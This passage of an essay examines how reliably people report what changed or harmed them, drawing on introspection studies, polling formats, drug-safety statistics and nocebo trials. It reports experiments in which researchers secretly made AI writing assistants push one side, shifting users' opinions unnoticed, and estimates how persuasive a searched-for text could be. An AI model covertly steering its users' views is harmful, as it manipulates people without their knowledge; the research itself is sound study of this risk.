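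Maier immediately asked them how they had thought of it. Some said it had just dawned on them. A psychology professor recalled thinking about swinging across a river and picturing monkeys in trees. Even after persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the cord that Maier had set swinging. He had also given some people a different hint beforehand by twirling a weight on a cord, which he had established didn't help anyone solve the problem. Everyone in that group said the useless hint had helped them and denied that the useful one had.

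In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) included Maier's experiment among their evidence when they argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. When asked why they did something, people look for a plausible cause, much as they would to explain a stranger's behaviour. Their answer will be right if the real cause was noticeable and is the sort of thing people expect to have that effect, but will probably be wrong otherwise.

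For a collection like Sabien's, the useless hint is the more worrying part of Maier's result. Someone who heard a striking remark at about the time they changed their life will find the remark a plausible cause, whether or not it made any difference, so the collection ends up with remarks that had no effect. It also lacks casual comments that did change someone, because people never report them, as with the forgotten hint.

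Nisbett had found similar mistakes in his own experiments. In 1966, he and Stanley Schachter gave people increasingly strong electric shocks. Some of them had first taken a dummy pill that they were told would cause a pounding heart and trembling hands. These people accepted four times as much current as people who could blame their symptoms only on the shocks. Yet only three of the twelve the experimenters interviewed said they had blamed the pill for their symptoms. A typical answer came from someone who had built radios as a teenager and had perhaps got used to shocks. When the experimenter explained his theory, people typically found it interesting and thought that many others had probably reasoned that way, but that they themselves had not.

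In another experiment, people with insomnia took dummy pills for two nights. Those who expected the pill to make them alert reported falling asleep 28% faster than before, apparently because they blamed the pill for their restlessness and stopped worrying about it. Those who expected it to relax them took 42% longer. Afterwards, participants attributed the change in their sleep to an exam that was now over, a problem with a girlfriend, or the day of the week. They insisted they had forgotten about the pill as soon as they took it.

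The participants may have been right to reject the experimenters' theory, since nobody could observe whether they had reasoned about the pills. Nisbett and Wilson replied that something about the pills had made the difference, whatever the process, and the participants hadn't mentioned them. That is a good reply, but it shows only that people can miss a cause that experimenters have carefully disguised, and most remarks that change someone's life are not disguised.

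In their best-known demonstration, Nisbett and Wilson asked people to choose the best of several identical pairs of stockings. Dean recounts in *What We Don’t Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People* that people preferred the right-most pair by about four to one, and nobody gave its position as a reason. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* lists other studies in which people tended to take the middle one of several pens, chairs or packets of chewing gum. Because the effect of position varies, shoppers could hardly have worked it out from general knowledge. The last pair they handled may actually have felt softer to them. If so, "it felt softer" was a true report of their experience but a poor explanation of what had produced it. The same may be true of many sincere accounts of powerful words.

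#### Replies to Nisbett and Wilson

*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively, and that an analysis of demand characteristics undermines their own data. Demand characteristics are cues about what an experimenter wants or how a good participant behaves. For example, someone who has just endured a lot of electric shocks may know that a dummy pill fooled him but deny it because he doesn't want to admit it to a psychologist.

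Another objection is that participants and outsiders will also give the same explanation when both are right. Nisbett and Wilson found that participants' explanations resembled the guesses of people who had only observed or heard about the situation, and they concluded that participants were guessing too. But if a woman says she is crying because her dog died, a neighbour would give the same explanation, and their agreement is no evidence that she lacks access to her own grief.

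Other critics complained that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report. They also reanalysed one of Nisbett's related experiments and found clear evidence that participants had some access to what had influenced them. They proposed studying the conditions under which people have such access, which is a more useful question than whether they have it at all. Defenders of verbal reports tend to prefer having people think aloud during a task, when there is less to forget, but people rarely do this while someone is persuading them in everyday life.

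An important part of Nisbett and Wilson's claim still stands. People can sincerely attribute a change to something that had no effect and overlook what caused it. Their accounts are more trustworthy when the supposed cause was obvious and of a kind that usually has that effect. The doctor's warning that makes a smoker quit meets both conditions, as do the facts that people credited in the conspiracy experiments.

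### Misremembered opinions

In 1970, Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell had students write essays against their own opinions. Earlier research had shown that people who feel they have freely chosen to write such an essay tend to move towards the position they defended, and this happened again. Bem and McConnell then asked the students what they had thought a week earlier, when they had first stated their opinions. A control group remembered accurately, but the students who had changed their minds said they had held their new opinion all along.

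George Goethals and Richard Reckman obtained a more dramatic result in 1973. They asked high school students for their opinions on thirty social issues, including busing children to schools outside their neighbourhood to integrate the schools racially. A week or two later, they formed discussion groups of three students who all supported busing or all opposed it. A fourth student in each group was secretly working for the experimenters and had prepared persuasive arguments for the other side.

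The arguments made opponents of busing much less opposed and turned most of its supporters against it. Goethals and Reckman then asked the students to recall their original opinions as accurately as they could, and reminded them that the experimenters would check their answers against the first questionnaire. Students who had not been in a discussion remembered well. But the original supporters who had been in one recalled having been, on average, against busing, and more strongly against it than the original opponents recalled being.

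None of the students said the discussion had changed their position. Most said it had made them more aware of the issues or had supported what they already thought. If they had received Sabien's form a week later, they would have had nothing to enter, even though a persuasive stranger had reversed their opinion on a major political question. Because of this kind of forgetting, any collection that relies on people noticing that they have changed will miss real cases.

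The students may have been embarrassed to admit that a classmate had won them over, although the threat of a check should have made them more careful. The discussion was also fairly calm, and some students just began nodding along. People probably remember changing their mind more easily after an upsetting argument than after a calm one. If so, collections of accounts will contain too many sudden changes and too few gradual ones. This is less of a problem on r/ChangeMyView, because posters have to write down their opinion before anyone argues with it.

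People can also overestimate how much they have changed. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, cite research in which people exaggerated how much their personalities had improved, including Michael Conway and Michael Ross's "Getting What You Want by Revising What You Had". People who want to have improved can convince themselves they did by remembering their former selves as worse than they were. Religious converts have a motive to do this, since a wicked youth makes a conversion more impressive, and so do people who have paid for a self-improvement course. A collection of such accounts will overstate how much people changed, even when some change did take place.

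### Questions that ask directly about change

Before Alabama's special election for the US Senate in 2017, a polling firm asked 575 registered voters whether allegations that the Republican candidate, Roy Moore, had committed sexual misconduct against four minors made them more or less likely to support him. While 38% said less likely, 29% said more likely, and among evangelical Christians more people chose "more likely" than "less likely". Many commentators were appalled. A kinder interpretation is that the voters who said "more likely" supported Moore anyway and used the only question in front of them to say so.

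Graham and Coppock call this kind of question the change format, because it asks people directly whether something made them more or less favourable. They found nearly 200 such questions in American polls from 2017 and 2018. They suspected that the answers suffer from response substitution, in which people who are asked how their opinion changed say what their opinion is instead. Similarly, a diner who liked a restaurant's service but hated the food may rate the service as terrible if nobody asks about the food.

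To test this, they needed to know how much a piece of information really changes people's attitudes. Let *Y*(1) be a person's attitude with the information, and *Y*(0) the attitude the same person would have at the same moment without it. The true effect on that person is

τ = *Y*(1) − *Y*(0)

Nobody can observe both what a voter thinks of a politician after reading about an accusation and what she would have thought if she hadn't read about it. Sometimes the unobserved outcome is easy to infer. A skydiver who lands safely with a parachute would almost certainly have died without one. The voter's opinion is much harder to infer. Asking her before and after she reads about the accusation only partly solves the problem, because other things may change in the meantime and her first answer may affect her second.

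However, a randomised experiment can estimate the average of τ across many people, and researchers can check what voters report about themselves against that estimate.

#### The accusation against Tony Cornish

One of their examples was Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator in Minnesota whom few people elsewhere had heard of. Participants read a short description of his career as a sheriff, game warden and politician. It included an accusation by a Democratic colleague that he had made inappropriate sexual comments, which he denied. Graham and Coppock randomly divided participants among three procedures:

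- **Change format.** Participants read everything and said whether the accusation made them more or less likely to support Cornish against a moderate Democrat.
- **Change format after a level question.** Participants first rated how likely they were to support him, and only then answered the question about change.
- **Counterfactual format.** Half the participants read the description with the accusation and half read it without. All of them rated their support on a seven-point scale. Those who had read the accusation then imagined that they didn't know about it and rated their support again. The others read the accusation and gave a second rating.

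The first ratings in the counterfactual format form an ordinary randomised experiment, which gives the true average effect apart from chance error. The difference between each person's two ratings shows how they believe they were affected.

| Result | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Change format: "less likely" | 87% | 24% |
| Change format: "no change" | 11% | 57% |
| Change format: "more likely" | 2% | 19% |
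| "Less likely" when the level question came first | 63% | 38% |
| Randomised comparison, in points | 0.02 | −2.01 |
| Counterfactual format, in points | −0.49 | −1.07 |

Many Democrats but few Republicans said the accusation had reduced their support for Cornish. The experiment found almost the reverse. Democrats supported him about as much with the accusation as without it, presumably because few of them would have voted for him anyway. Republican support, which was higher without the accusation, fell by two points out of a possible six.

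Democrats overreported change. Republicans underreported it, since most said that the accusation made no difference even though it had a large effect on their group. Response substitution explains both answers. It is natural for a Democrat who dislikes Cornish to express that by answering "less likely", and for a Republican who still prefers Cornish to a Democrat to answer "no change". Response substitution would cause a collection of accounts to include changes that never happened and omit some that did.

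Asking for the level first let people express their opinion before the question about change, and the share of Democrats who said "less likely" dropped by 24 percentage points. Across the nine pieces of information Graham and Coppock tested this way, the share of people reporting any change fell by about ten points. The drop was 13.5 points among Democrats, 7.9 among Republicans and 2.2 among independents, who have less partisan feeling to express. The figure for independents is very uncertain.

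Answers in the counterfactual format were more accurate but still off. Democrats thought they had lost half a point of enthusiasm for Cornish, and Republicans noticed only about half of their real change. But only 53 Democrats and 37 Republicans answered the plain change question, and the true effect on Democrats could lie anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.65. The Democrats' own estimate falls within that range, so they may have been roughly right, while the Republicans' estimate falls well outside the range for their party.

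*Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021)* lists four corrections to the article, none of which changes the figures for Cornish or the main conclusion. Two column headings in an appendix table were swapped, the reduction among Democrats rounds to 13 points, not 14, and a correlation was slightly too low. The fourth correction concerns cases in which the counterfactual format got the direction of an effect wrong. The article had described them all as too close to zero to matter, but the Democrats' half-point drop in support for Cornish was clearly different from zero.

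#### Other information and the Trump indictment

Graham and Coppock compared the formats on ten pieces of information, separately for each party. The change format gave the opposite direction from the experiment in 12 of the 20 comparisons, about as many as random guessing would, and the counterfactual format did so in 3. Some true effects were so close to zero that their direction in the experiment was partly luck, which makes the change format look a little worse than it is. But luck doesn't explain its failure on the 2017 tax cuts. After reading a list of the law's provisions, 70% of Republicans said the information made them more supportive and none said less, while 58% of Democrats said it made them less supportive. In the experiment, the list had small effects in both parties that could easily have been due to chance.

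The same problem appeared after prosecutors indicted Donald Trump in June 2023 for allegedly mishandling classified documents. Later that month, Barari, Coppock and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,011 Americans for *Did Trump's Indictments Rally His Base?* In the change format, 43% of Republican primary voters said the indictment made them more likely to vote for him, and 16% said less likely. In the counterfactual format, they gave themselves a 64.1% chance of voting for him, and thought it would have been 65.7% if they hadn't known about the indictment. By their own estimates, the indictment had lowered their chance of voting for him by 1.6 percentage points.

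No experiment could settle which answer was right, because over 90% of people had already heard the news. An average of other polls put Trump at 53.8% the day before the indictment and 53.5% in the week after, which fits the counterfactual answers better, although his main rival was also doing badly at the time. Barari and colleagues ruled out one alternative explanation, that earlier counterfactual questions had used scales too coarse to register small changes. They used a scale from 0 to 100, and even when they counted a one-point difference as a change, the counterfactual format showed far fewer Republicans becoming more favourable to Trump than the change format did.

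Sabien could have used this method by asking people what they believe or do now and what they think they would believe or do if nobody had made the remark. A convert could then say that he suspects he would have joined the church a year later anyway. His guess might still be poor, because it is harder to imagine ten years without a conversation than to imagine not having read a paragraph. The method is less necessary when other people can confirm part of an account. If a man says he threw away his cigarettes on the day of a doctor's warning, his family can confirm that he stopped, so he is doing more than expressing his dislike of smoking.

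### Influence that nobody reports

In all these studies, people knew which information the question was about, but someone who never noticed an influence can't describe it, however the question is asked. Nisbett and Wilson mention a 1975 experiment in which people followed a voice in one ear while short sequences of tones played in the other. The participants reported hearing no tones and couldn't tell the sequences from new ones afterwards, yet they liked the old ones better. Language models can influence opinions on public questions in a similarly inconspicuous way.

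In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help. The others used a writing assistant based on GPT-3, which suggested how to continue whenever they paused for three quarters of a second. They could accept its suggestion word by word, ignore it or ask for a new one. The researchers split these participants into two groups and secretly instructed the model to argue that social media is good for society in the first group's suggestions and bad in the second's.

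People who wrote with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and the unfavourable assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. People with an assistant wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and took only 11.5% entirely from the model, so they weren't just accepting its suggestions.

The participants' opinions shifted too. In a survey after the writing task, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The shifts were 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the unfavourable one, much smaller than those in the conspiracy experiments. But participants in the conspiracy experiments knew they were discussing their beliefs with a machine, while participants in this study thought they were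 getting help with a post.

Few people noticed that the assistant was one-sided. Only 10% of those who shared its opinion and 30% of those who disagreed with it said that its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable. About 34% of those who shared its opinion thought that it had inspired or changed their argument, compared with 20% of those who didn't.

Most people who denied being influenced may have been correct, because the difference between 45% and 35% could mean that the assistant changed the answers of only one person in ten. To find out, researchers would need to compare the opinions of people who denied any influence with those of similar people in the control group. The division between people who agreed and disagreed with the assistant is also unreliable, because Jakesch and colleagues asked about people's original opinions only at the end. By then the assistant had slightly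 shifted those recollections, by 14% of a standard deviation, much as the discussions had shifted the students' memories of their earlier views on busing.

A follow-up by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, extended the result to more contentious issues, including the death penalty and whether felons should vote. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, opinions in two experiments with over 2,500 people moved almost half a point, on a scale from 1 to 5, towards the position the assistant's suggestions favoured. Roughly three quarters of those who had used the assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

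PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggested text. These people chose to ignore the suggestions, so they may already have differed from the control group. Still, it seems that reading a suggestion can influence people somewhat even if they reject it. The assistant also shifted opinions more than a plain list of arguments did, so the arguments alone probably don't explain its effect. Perhaps an argument is more persuasive when people see it while they are partway through writing a sentence.

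The researchers tried warning people about the bias beforehand and telling them about it afterwards, but "nothing helped", Naaman said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. So even people who know about an influence may not be able to work out how much it has changed them, or correct for it.

An influence of this kind would almost never appear in a collection like Sabien's, because he asked for something a person said, and here nobody said anything that the writer would remember as a turning point. The cases missing because people forgot their old opinion or never noticed the influence can't offset the ones that people exaggerate or credit to the wrong remark, because the two groups are so different. A collection will tend to contain too many striking remarks that fit the story people tell about themselves, and too few of the small, repeated suggestions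 that a language model can supply all day.

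## What volunteered accounts can show about frequency and about language models

Even if everyone who answered a call like Sabien's remembered the remark correctly and was right about what it had done to them, their replies would show only that remarks sometimes change or harm people in these ways, not how often.

Doctors face the same limit with the side effects of drugs. They usually treat a single report as weak evidence, because the patient might have fallen ill anyway. But Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, argue that a few kinds of report need no confirmation. If a laboratory finds that a patient's kidney stone consists almost entirely of triamterene, a drug the patient was taking, then the drug caused the stone or at least contributed heavily to it. Doctors would still need further studies to work out how many patients get such stones.

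The content of a belief can sometimes show its source in a similar way. Downton's victim believed that her husband had broken both legs, and she could hardly have got that idea from anyone but Downton. Her vomiting and weeks of illness had no such content, so the case for blaming the joke rests on their timing and her good health beforehand. When doctors suspect that a drug caused a symptom, they can strengthen the case by giving the drug again and seeing whether the symptom returns. This test doesn't work for shocking news, because the person has already heard it.

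### The people who don't reply

Even if every volunteered account is true, the accounts don't show how common harm is. In an invented example, a call for accounts reaches 50,000 readers, 1,000 of them answer, and 20 of those report lasting harm from one remark. If every harmed reader answered, the rate of harm is 20 in 50,000, or 0.04%. If harmed readers answered at the same 2% rate as everyone else, there were 1,000 of them, and the rate of harm is 2%.

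In general, if *q* is the share of harmed readers who answer, then

rate of harm = 20 / (50,000 × *q*)

If one harmed reader in ten answered, the rate is 0.4%. If shame kept all but one in two hundred from answering, it is 8%. The replies contain no information about *q*, and more replies of the same kind wouldn't provide any.

In *Computing limits on medicine risks based on collections of individual case reports*, Caster, Norén and Edwards (2014) use the same two calculations for drugs. Their lower limit on the risk of a side effect is the number of reports of it divided by the number of people who took the drug. Their upper limit is the share of all reports about the drug that mention that side effect. The upper limit holds only if people report this effect at least as readily as the drug's other effects and a course of treatment leads on average to no more than one episode of illness.

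They tried the method on Pandemrix, a swine flu vaccine suspected of causing narcolepsy, a rare sleep disorder. In Finland, 688,566 people aged 4 to 19 received the vaccine. By mid-August 2010, the authorities had received 177 reports about it for this age group, one of which mentioned narcolepsy. The limits were therefore about 0.00015% and 0.56%. Epidemiologists found 46 actual cases, or 0.0067%. The true figure lay between the limits, but the upper limit was nearly 4,000 times the lower one.

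The upper limit is less reliable for remarks than for drugs. A doctor can report a drug reaction for a patient who is too ill to do it, but a form like Sabien's relies on the person who heard the remark to report it. The people a remark hurt most may be the least willing to write it down, and some may be dead. His form also gave people no reason to reply if no remark had ever changed them.

Volunteered answers can mislead in either direction. In 1975 the advice columnist Ann Landers asked her readers whether they would have children if they could live their lives again. According to Econlib (2008), over 10,000 people replied and 70% said no. When the newspaper *Newsday* put the question to a national random sample, 91% said yes. Macmillan's *How to sample badly*, from a statistics textbook, gives the standard explanation that people with strong feelings, especially negative ones, are more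 likely to write in. But when *Good Housekeeping* also asked its readers to write in, 95% of those who did said they would have children again.

Landers gave the textbook's explanation and another, that people told her things they wouldn't dare tell anyone else. If she was right about the second, a random sample will miss some real regret because people won't admit it to an interviewer. This matters for remarks too, since a woman may find it easier to write down anonymously what her mother once said about her body than to tell an interviewer in person.

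### When nobody reports harm

A collection with no harmful remarks in it would be just as hard to interpret. For a random sample, statisticians have a simple rule. If a share *p* of the population has suffered some harm, the chance that a random sample of *n* people includes none of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5% and solving for *p* gives

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

If nobody in a random sample of 1,000 people reports harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, because at that rate one sample in twenty would include no case. This is called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder to surgeons, takes the rule from the statistician James Hanley's 1983 paper "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?" A surgeon who has done thirty operations without a death can rule out only death rates above about 10%.

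The rule fails for volunteers because it assumes that harmed people are as likely to be in the sample as anyone else. If harmed people never reply, we should expect a million cheerful answers whether the true rate is zero or 10%. *Missing data as data* makes a similar point about burglary. If 99% of a city's residents report that they haven't had a burglary and the rest are silent, burglary is probably rare there, but the same report from only 10% of residents is much weaker evidence. A random sample doesn't help either if the question misses the harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers told that a treatment had no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them and for how long.

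An upper limit of 0.3% would still allow for up to three million harmed people among a billion chatbot users, though the true number could be far lower or zero. To bring the limit down to one in a million, researchers would need a random sample of three million people without any cases. A limit based on remarks people have heard from each other also wouldn't apply to a chatbot, which may be gentler than the average relative or may talk to its users for much longer.

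### Lessons from drug safety

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has collected voluntary reports of side effects for decades, without requiring proof that the drug was to blame. FDA's *Drug Adverse Event Overview* warns that publicity affects how many reports arrive and that many events go unreported, and it advises against using the reports to estimate how common an effect is. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away. The national reporting programme received reports of about 4% of the 674 episodes over six years. People probably don't report harm from a remark more reliably than doctors report this reaction.

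Volunteered reports are good at raising suspicions. In 2011 the FDA noticed unexpectedly many reports of coeliac disease, a bowel disorder, in people taking the blood-pressure drug olmesartan. In figures that Caster and colleagues compiled for 2007 to 2011, the disease appeared in 31 of 5,243 American reports about olmesartan (0.6%), but in only 26 of 23,272 about a rival drug, amlodipine (0.1%). In health records, however, coeliac disease turned up in 0.026% of new olmesartan users and 0.036% of new amlodipine users. The reports were badly misleading about how the two drugs compared on coeliac disease, but they had pointed towards a real danger. In 2013 the FDA warned that olmesartan can cause a severe bowel illness that resembles coeliac disease.

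Regulators therefore tell companies not to use voluntary reports to estimate how common a side effect is. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, they recommend the rule of three instead when the effect never appeared in the trials, although this can make a very rare effect look more common than it is.

A collection of remarks would also be worse than a drug database at revealing possible causes of harm. Every packet of olmesartan contains the same substance, so reports about it accumulate until somebody notices. A thousand people who each describe the remark that hurt them most will mostly describe different remarks, so no single one will stand out. Reports might still accumulate about a kind of speaker, such as doctors giving a diagnosis, or about a particular chatbot, even though it says something different to everyone. The company that runs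 the chatbot also knows how many people use it, whereas nobody knows how many people have heard a declaration of love.

### Searching through many texts

Even a perfect survey would cover only what people have happened to say to each other. Someone with a language model could test a million texts and keep the most effective one, which may be far stronger than anything in the survey.

How much stronger the best text is depends on how the effects vary. If they follow a normal distribution, a bell-shaped curve in which extreme values are very rare, the best of 1,000 texts would on average be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million about 4.9. Writing and testing a thousand times as many texts would therefore add less than 2 standard deviations.

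Political advertising gives some idea of how large the standard deviation of persuasive effects might be. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, analysed 617 ads that American campaigns had tested on over 500,000 people. In 2018, the average ad shifted people's voting intentions by 2.3 percentage points, and the true effects had a standard deviation of 1.4 points, according to *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*. In the 2020 presidential race, the average was 0.8 points and the standard deviation 0.3. If the effects of ads like those from 2018 followed a bell curve, the best of a thousand ads would shift intentions by about 7 points and the best of a million by about 9. For the presidential ads, the figures would be about 2 and 2.5. Any of these effects would be valuable to a campaign, but they are all far weaker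 than the effect of Cherniak's Riddle.

The bell curve is an assumption, though, and the argument that a dangerous text could exist depends on that assumption being wrong. If very strong texts are less rare than a bell curve implies, the chance of an effect larger than *x* might fall in proportion to 1/*x*³. The effect of the strongest text would then grow with the cube root of the number tried, so a search through a million texts would find one ten times as strong as a search through a thousand. We can't determine the shape of the curve that far out from 617 ads or a thousand accounts. A sufficiently extreme text might also work in a way that no ordinary remark does, and then we couldn't use the curve for ordinary remarks to predict its effect.

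#### The trouble with measuring success

Testing may also fail to identify the best text, because each test has a limited number of readers and some mediocre texts will do well by luck. If the standard deviation of the measurement errors is three times that of the true effects, the apparent winner among 1,000 texts will look about ten standard deviations better than average, measured on the scale of the true effects. Its true advantage will be only about one standard deviation. For the apparent winner among a million texts, the true advantage will be about one and a half. More readers per text would reduce the errors, but testing a million texts with a thousand readers each would take a billion readings.

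Someone who could predict which texts work wouldn't have to test them all. Hewitt and colleagues looked at whether ads were more successful when they were angry or enthusiastic, cited facts, attacked an opponent or used ordinary people as speakers. Almost none of these features predicted success consistently from one set of elections to another.

A model can do better if the effect is easy to measure. In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) scanned people's brains as they took in 1,000 sentences. They used the results to build a program that predicts how strongly a sentence will activate the brain's language areas, then used it to choose new sentences predicted to produce very strong or very weak activity. EL Gazette reports that they chose two sets of 250 from 1.8 million sentences, and names GPT2-XL, a large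 version of the language model that had made Sabien curious. The sentences had the predicted effects in people the researchers hadn't scanned before. The strength of the brain's response depended mainly on how surprising and how well formed a sentence was.

The researchers searched for sentences with an unusual effect on the brain and found them. But strong activity in the language areas shows only that those areas are working hard, as they might on a clumsy sentence. The researchers could measure that activity within seconds, whereas nobody has a quick measure of lasting harm. People's immediate answers are a poor substitute. Hewitt and colleagues estimate that an ad's effect in a survey is roughly 100 times its effect in a real campaign.

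#### What a text lacks

The effect of a declaration of love depends on who makes it, to whom and when. If most lasting change is like that, a program that tried a million wordings but sent them all from a stranger would be varying the wrong thing.

Suppose wording accounts for a tenth of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) in how strongly remarks affect people, and speaker, relationship and timing account for the rest. The standard deviation due to wording alone is then √0.1, or about 0.32, of the total. The best of a million wordings would be 4.9 × 0.32 ≈ 1.5 total standard deviations above average, while the strongest of a thousand ordinary remarks, which vary in all these ways, would be 3.2 above. The one-tenth is only a guess, but unless wording matters a good deal more than that, people will hear stronger remarks by chance in ordinary life than a machine could produce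 by improving the wording alone.

Accounts from everyday life aren't a representative sample of ordinary remarks. Someone who hears a thousand sentences a day has heard about eleven million by the age of thirty, and reports the one that mattered most. A thousand such accounts are therefore selected from about eleven billion sentences. If any short, ordinary sentence could devastate whoever heard it, somebody would probably have said it by now, and others would have noticed and repeated it.

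But a text can have more effect because of who the reader thinks sent it. A message that appears to come from a man's daughter has some of her importance to him, whoever wrote it, and Downton's joke worked because his victim had no reason to doubt him. A model that talks with someone every day for months can learn when they are low and may come to matter to them, so it would no longer be relying on a text alone. However, it couldn't freely try out messages on one person, because every attempt changes the person, and some messages, such as a first declaration of love, can't be repeated.

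### A better questionnaire

A more careful collection than the 2019 form could at least find out how often people believe a remark has harmed them, and check some of their accounts. It might work as follows:

1. Draw a random sample, for example by writing to randomly chosen addresses. Pay people the same whether or not they have anything to report, ask those who don't to say so, and keep a count of those who never reply. Then try harder to reach some of the silent ones, to see whether they differ.
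2. Allow one remark per entry, and count changes that came from whole conversations separately.
3. Ask for the exact words, how sure the person is of them, and whether they have them in writing. Strangers can then rate the words without the story.
4. Ask who said it, how well the two knew each other, where they were, and what else was happening in the hearer's life. Ask too whether anyone had said the same thing before without effect. If so, the wording probably wasn't decisive.
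5. Use the counterfactual format, which did better than direct questions about change in the experiments on political news.
6. Look for a witness or a written record, such as a diary, a saved message, a medical file or a friend who knew the person before and after.
7. Ask again six months later. Meanwhile, have a smaller group note down striking remarks every week, so that the collection includes remarks that seemed important and came to nothing.
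8. Look after people who report harm. Warn them beforehand that the questions may be painful, let them skip any of them, and have somebody trained to call those who are still in distress.

Follow-up and care conflict with the anonymity Sabien offered, because nobody can contact an anonymous respondent. A separate organisation could hold respondents' names and pass on messages without seeing their answers.

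Random sampling affects the quality of answers as well as who replies. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, surveyed 11,114 Americans who had signed up for online polls, and 10% said they had visited the International Space Station. These respondents mostly want to finish quickly and collect a reward. Questions designed to catch them reduced the share of unusable written answers only from 12% to 7%. Mercer says polls that recruit a random sample offline generally don't have this problem.

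When an experience is rare, a few mistaken reports from honest people can outnumber the true ones. *Defensive Gun Uses* makes this point about Americans who say they have used a gun in self-defence. Estimates of such uses range from 108,000 to 2.5 million a year. If one person in a thousand has suffered lasting harm from a single remark, and 1% of everyone else mistakenly reports such harm, a random sample of 10,000 would produce about ten true reports and a hundred false ones. The survey's estimate would be about eleven times the true rate.

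The witnesses and records are therefore essential. To keep the cost down, the researchers could ask all 10,000 people one short question, then interview everyone who says yes and a few hundred who say no. Some who say no may recall a harmful remark once an interviewer gives them time. Even if the checks removed every false report, the ten true ones left would be compatible with a real rate from about half to nearly twice what the survey found.

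## Experiments on harm from reading or hearing a text

A survey cannot replace a randomised trial, even when witnesses and records support it. Ethics committees are unlikely to approve a trial in which strangers hear the cruellest possible sentences. But doctors tell patients every day that a pill may make them ill or that a needle will hurt, and researchers can vary what the doctors say. Much of the best evidence on harmful words therefore comes from medicine.

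### Warnings that bring on symptoms

Finasteride is a drug for an enlarged prostate that sometimes causes sexual problems. Mondaini, Gontero and colleagues (2007), in *Finasteride 5 mg and Sexual Side Effects*, gave it for a year to 120 men who had no such problems, calling it "X compound" to hide what it was. All the men were told that it worked. One of two randomly assigned groups was also told that it might cause erectile dysfunction, reduced libido or problems with ejaculation, but that these were uncommon. Among the men who completed the study, 24 of the 55 who had been warned (43.6%) reported at least one of these problems after a year, compared with 8 of the 52 who hadn't (15.3%).

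Both groups took the same drug, so the warning is the likely cause of the difference. On these figures, a single sentence caused a problem for more than one in four of the men who heard it. Because the groups were so small, the true share could be from about one in eight to nearly one in two.

This is a nocebo effect. A man who expects erectile dysfunction may worry, and worry can cause it. He may also notice and report an episode that another man would forget. The researchers used questionnaires, which can't distinguish between these explanations. Six months later, only three men still had erectile dysfunction, and another drug resolved it.

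Other researchers have run similar comparisons. *Nocebo effects in long-term health conditions* (Church, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of silodosin, another prostate drug. *The Nocebo Effect* (Colloca, 2023) reports on patients who had a lumbar puncture, in which a doctor draws fluid from around the spinal cord with a needle. In *Nocebo effects of a simplified package leaflet compared to unstandardised oral information* (Prediger, Meyer and colleagues, 2019), surgical patients in Cologne received the standard leaflet for ibuprofen, a simplified leaflet, or no leaflet.

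| Patients | Symptom | With warning | Without warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 107 men taking finasteride | Any sexual problem | 43.6% | 15.3% |
| 120 men taking silodosin | Reduced semen volume | 43.3% | 13.3% |
| 28 people having a lumbar puncture | Headache | 7 of 15 | 0 of 13 |
| 67 people taking ibuprofen (standard leaflet or none) | Side effects typical of the drug | 23.5% | 12.1% |

The silodosin result is the hardest to interpret because the drug itself often reduces semen volume, so the men who heard the warning may just have been more likely to notice a real effect.

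The ibuprofen trial is the closest of the four to a test of reading. The result for the simplified leaflet, 17.1%, fell between those for the other two conditions, as one would expect if frightening leaflets cause symptoms. But the differences could easily be due to chance, and only 28 of the 34 people who received the standard leaflet are known to have read it. A trial of heart drugs that Colloca cites provides better evidence that written warnings matter. Where the consent form mentioned stomach and bowel side effects, there was about a sixfold increase in such symptoms and in patients dropping out. However, the wording differed between hospitals and was not assigned to patients at random.

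#### How often the warnings work

*Identifying the psychological effects of nocebo education* (Görner, Spotts and Geers, 2024) cites a meta-analysis that combined the results of 130 nocebo experiments. On average, expecting a symptom raised symptom scores by 0.52 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the typical person who expected the symptom would score higher than about 70% of those who didn't.

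Results are less consistent among people who are already ill. Church and colleagues found 13 experiments on patients with long-term conditions but couldn't combine their results, because the methods differed too much. In one, 152 people with back pain had acupuncture after either a mild or an intense briefing on its side effects. Those given the intense briefing reported about 31% more side effects, but the true figure could be anywhere from a 6% fall to an 82% rise. In another, psychiatric patients who had been told about their medicine's side effects reported fewer of them and were less likely to stop taking it. The review's summary table lists this as a significant nocebo effect, although it is the reverse of one. The researchers hadn't assigned those patients at random, so the better-informed patients may have differed in other ways.

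Holzhüter and Hamann (2020), in *Nocebo effects by providing informed consent in shared decision making?*, gave 51 psychiatric inpatients a placebo in place of their sleeping medicine and told them it was a placebo. Patients randomly assigned to hear a thorough account of possible side effects didn't feel significantly more impaired than those who heard little about them. The study was too small to rule out a moderate effect, and patients who know that a pill contains no drug have less reason to fear it.

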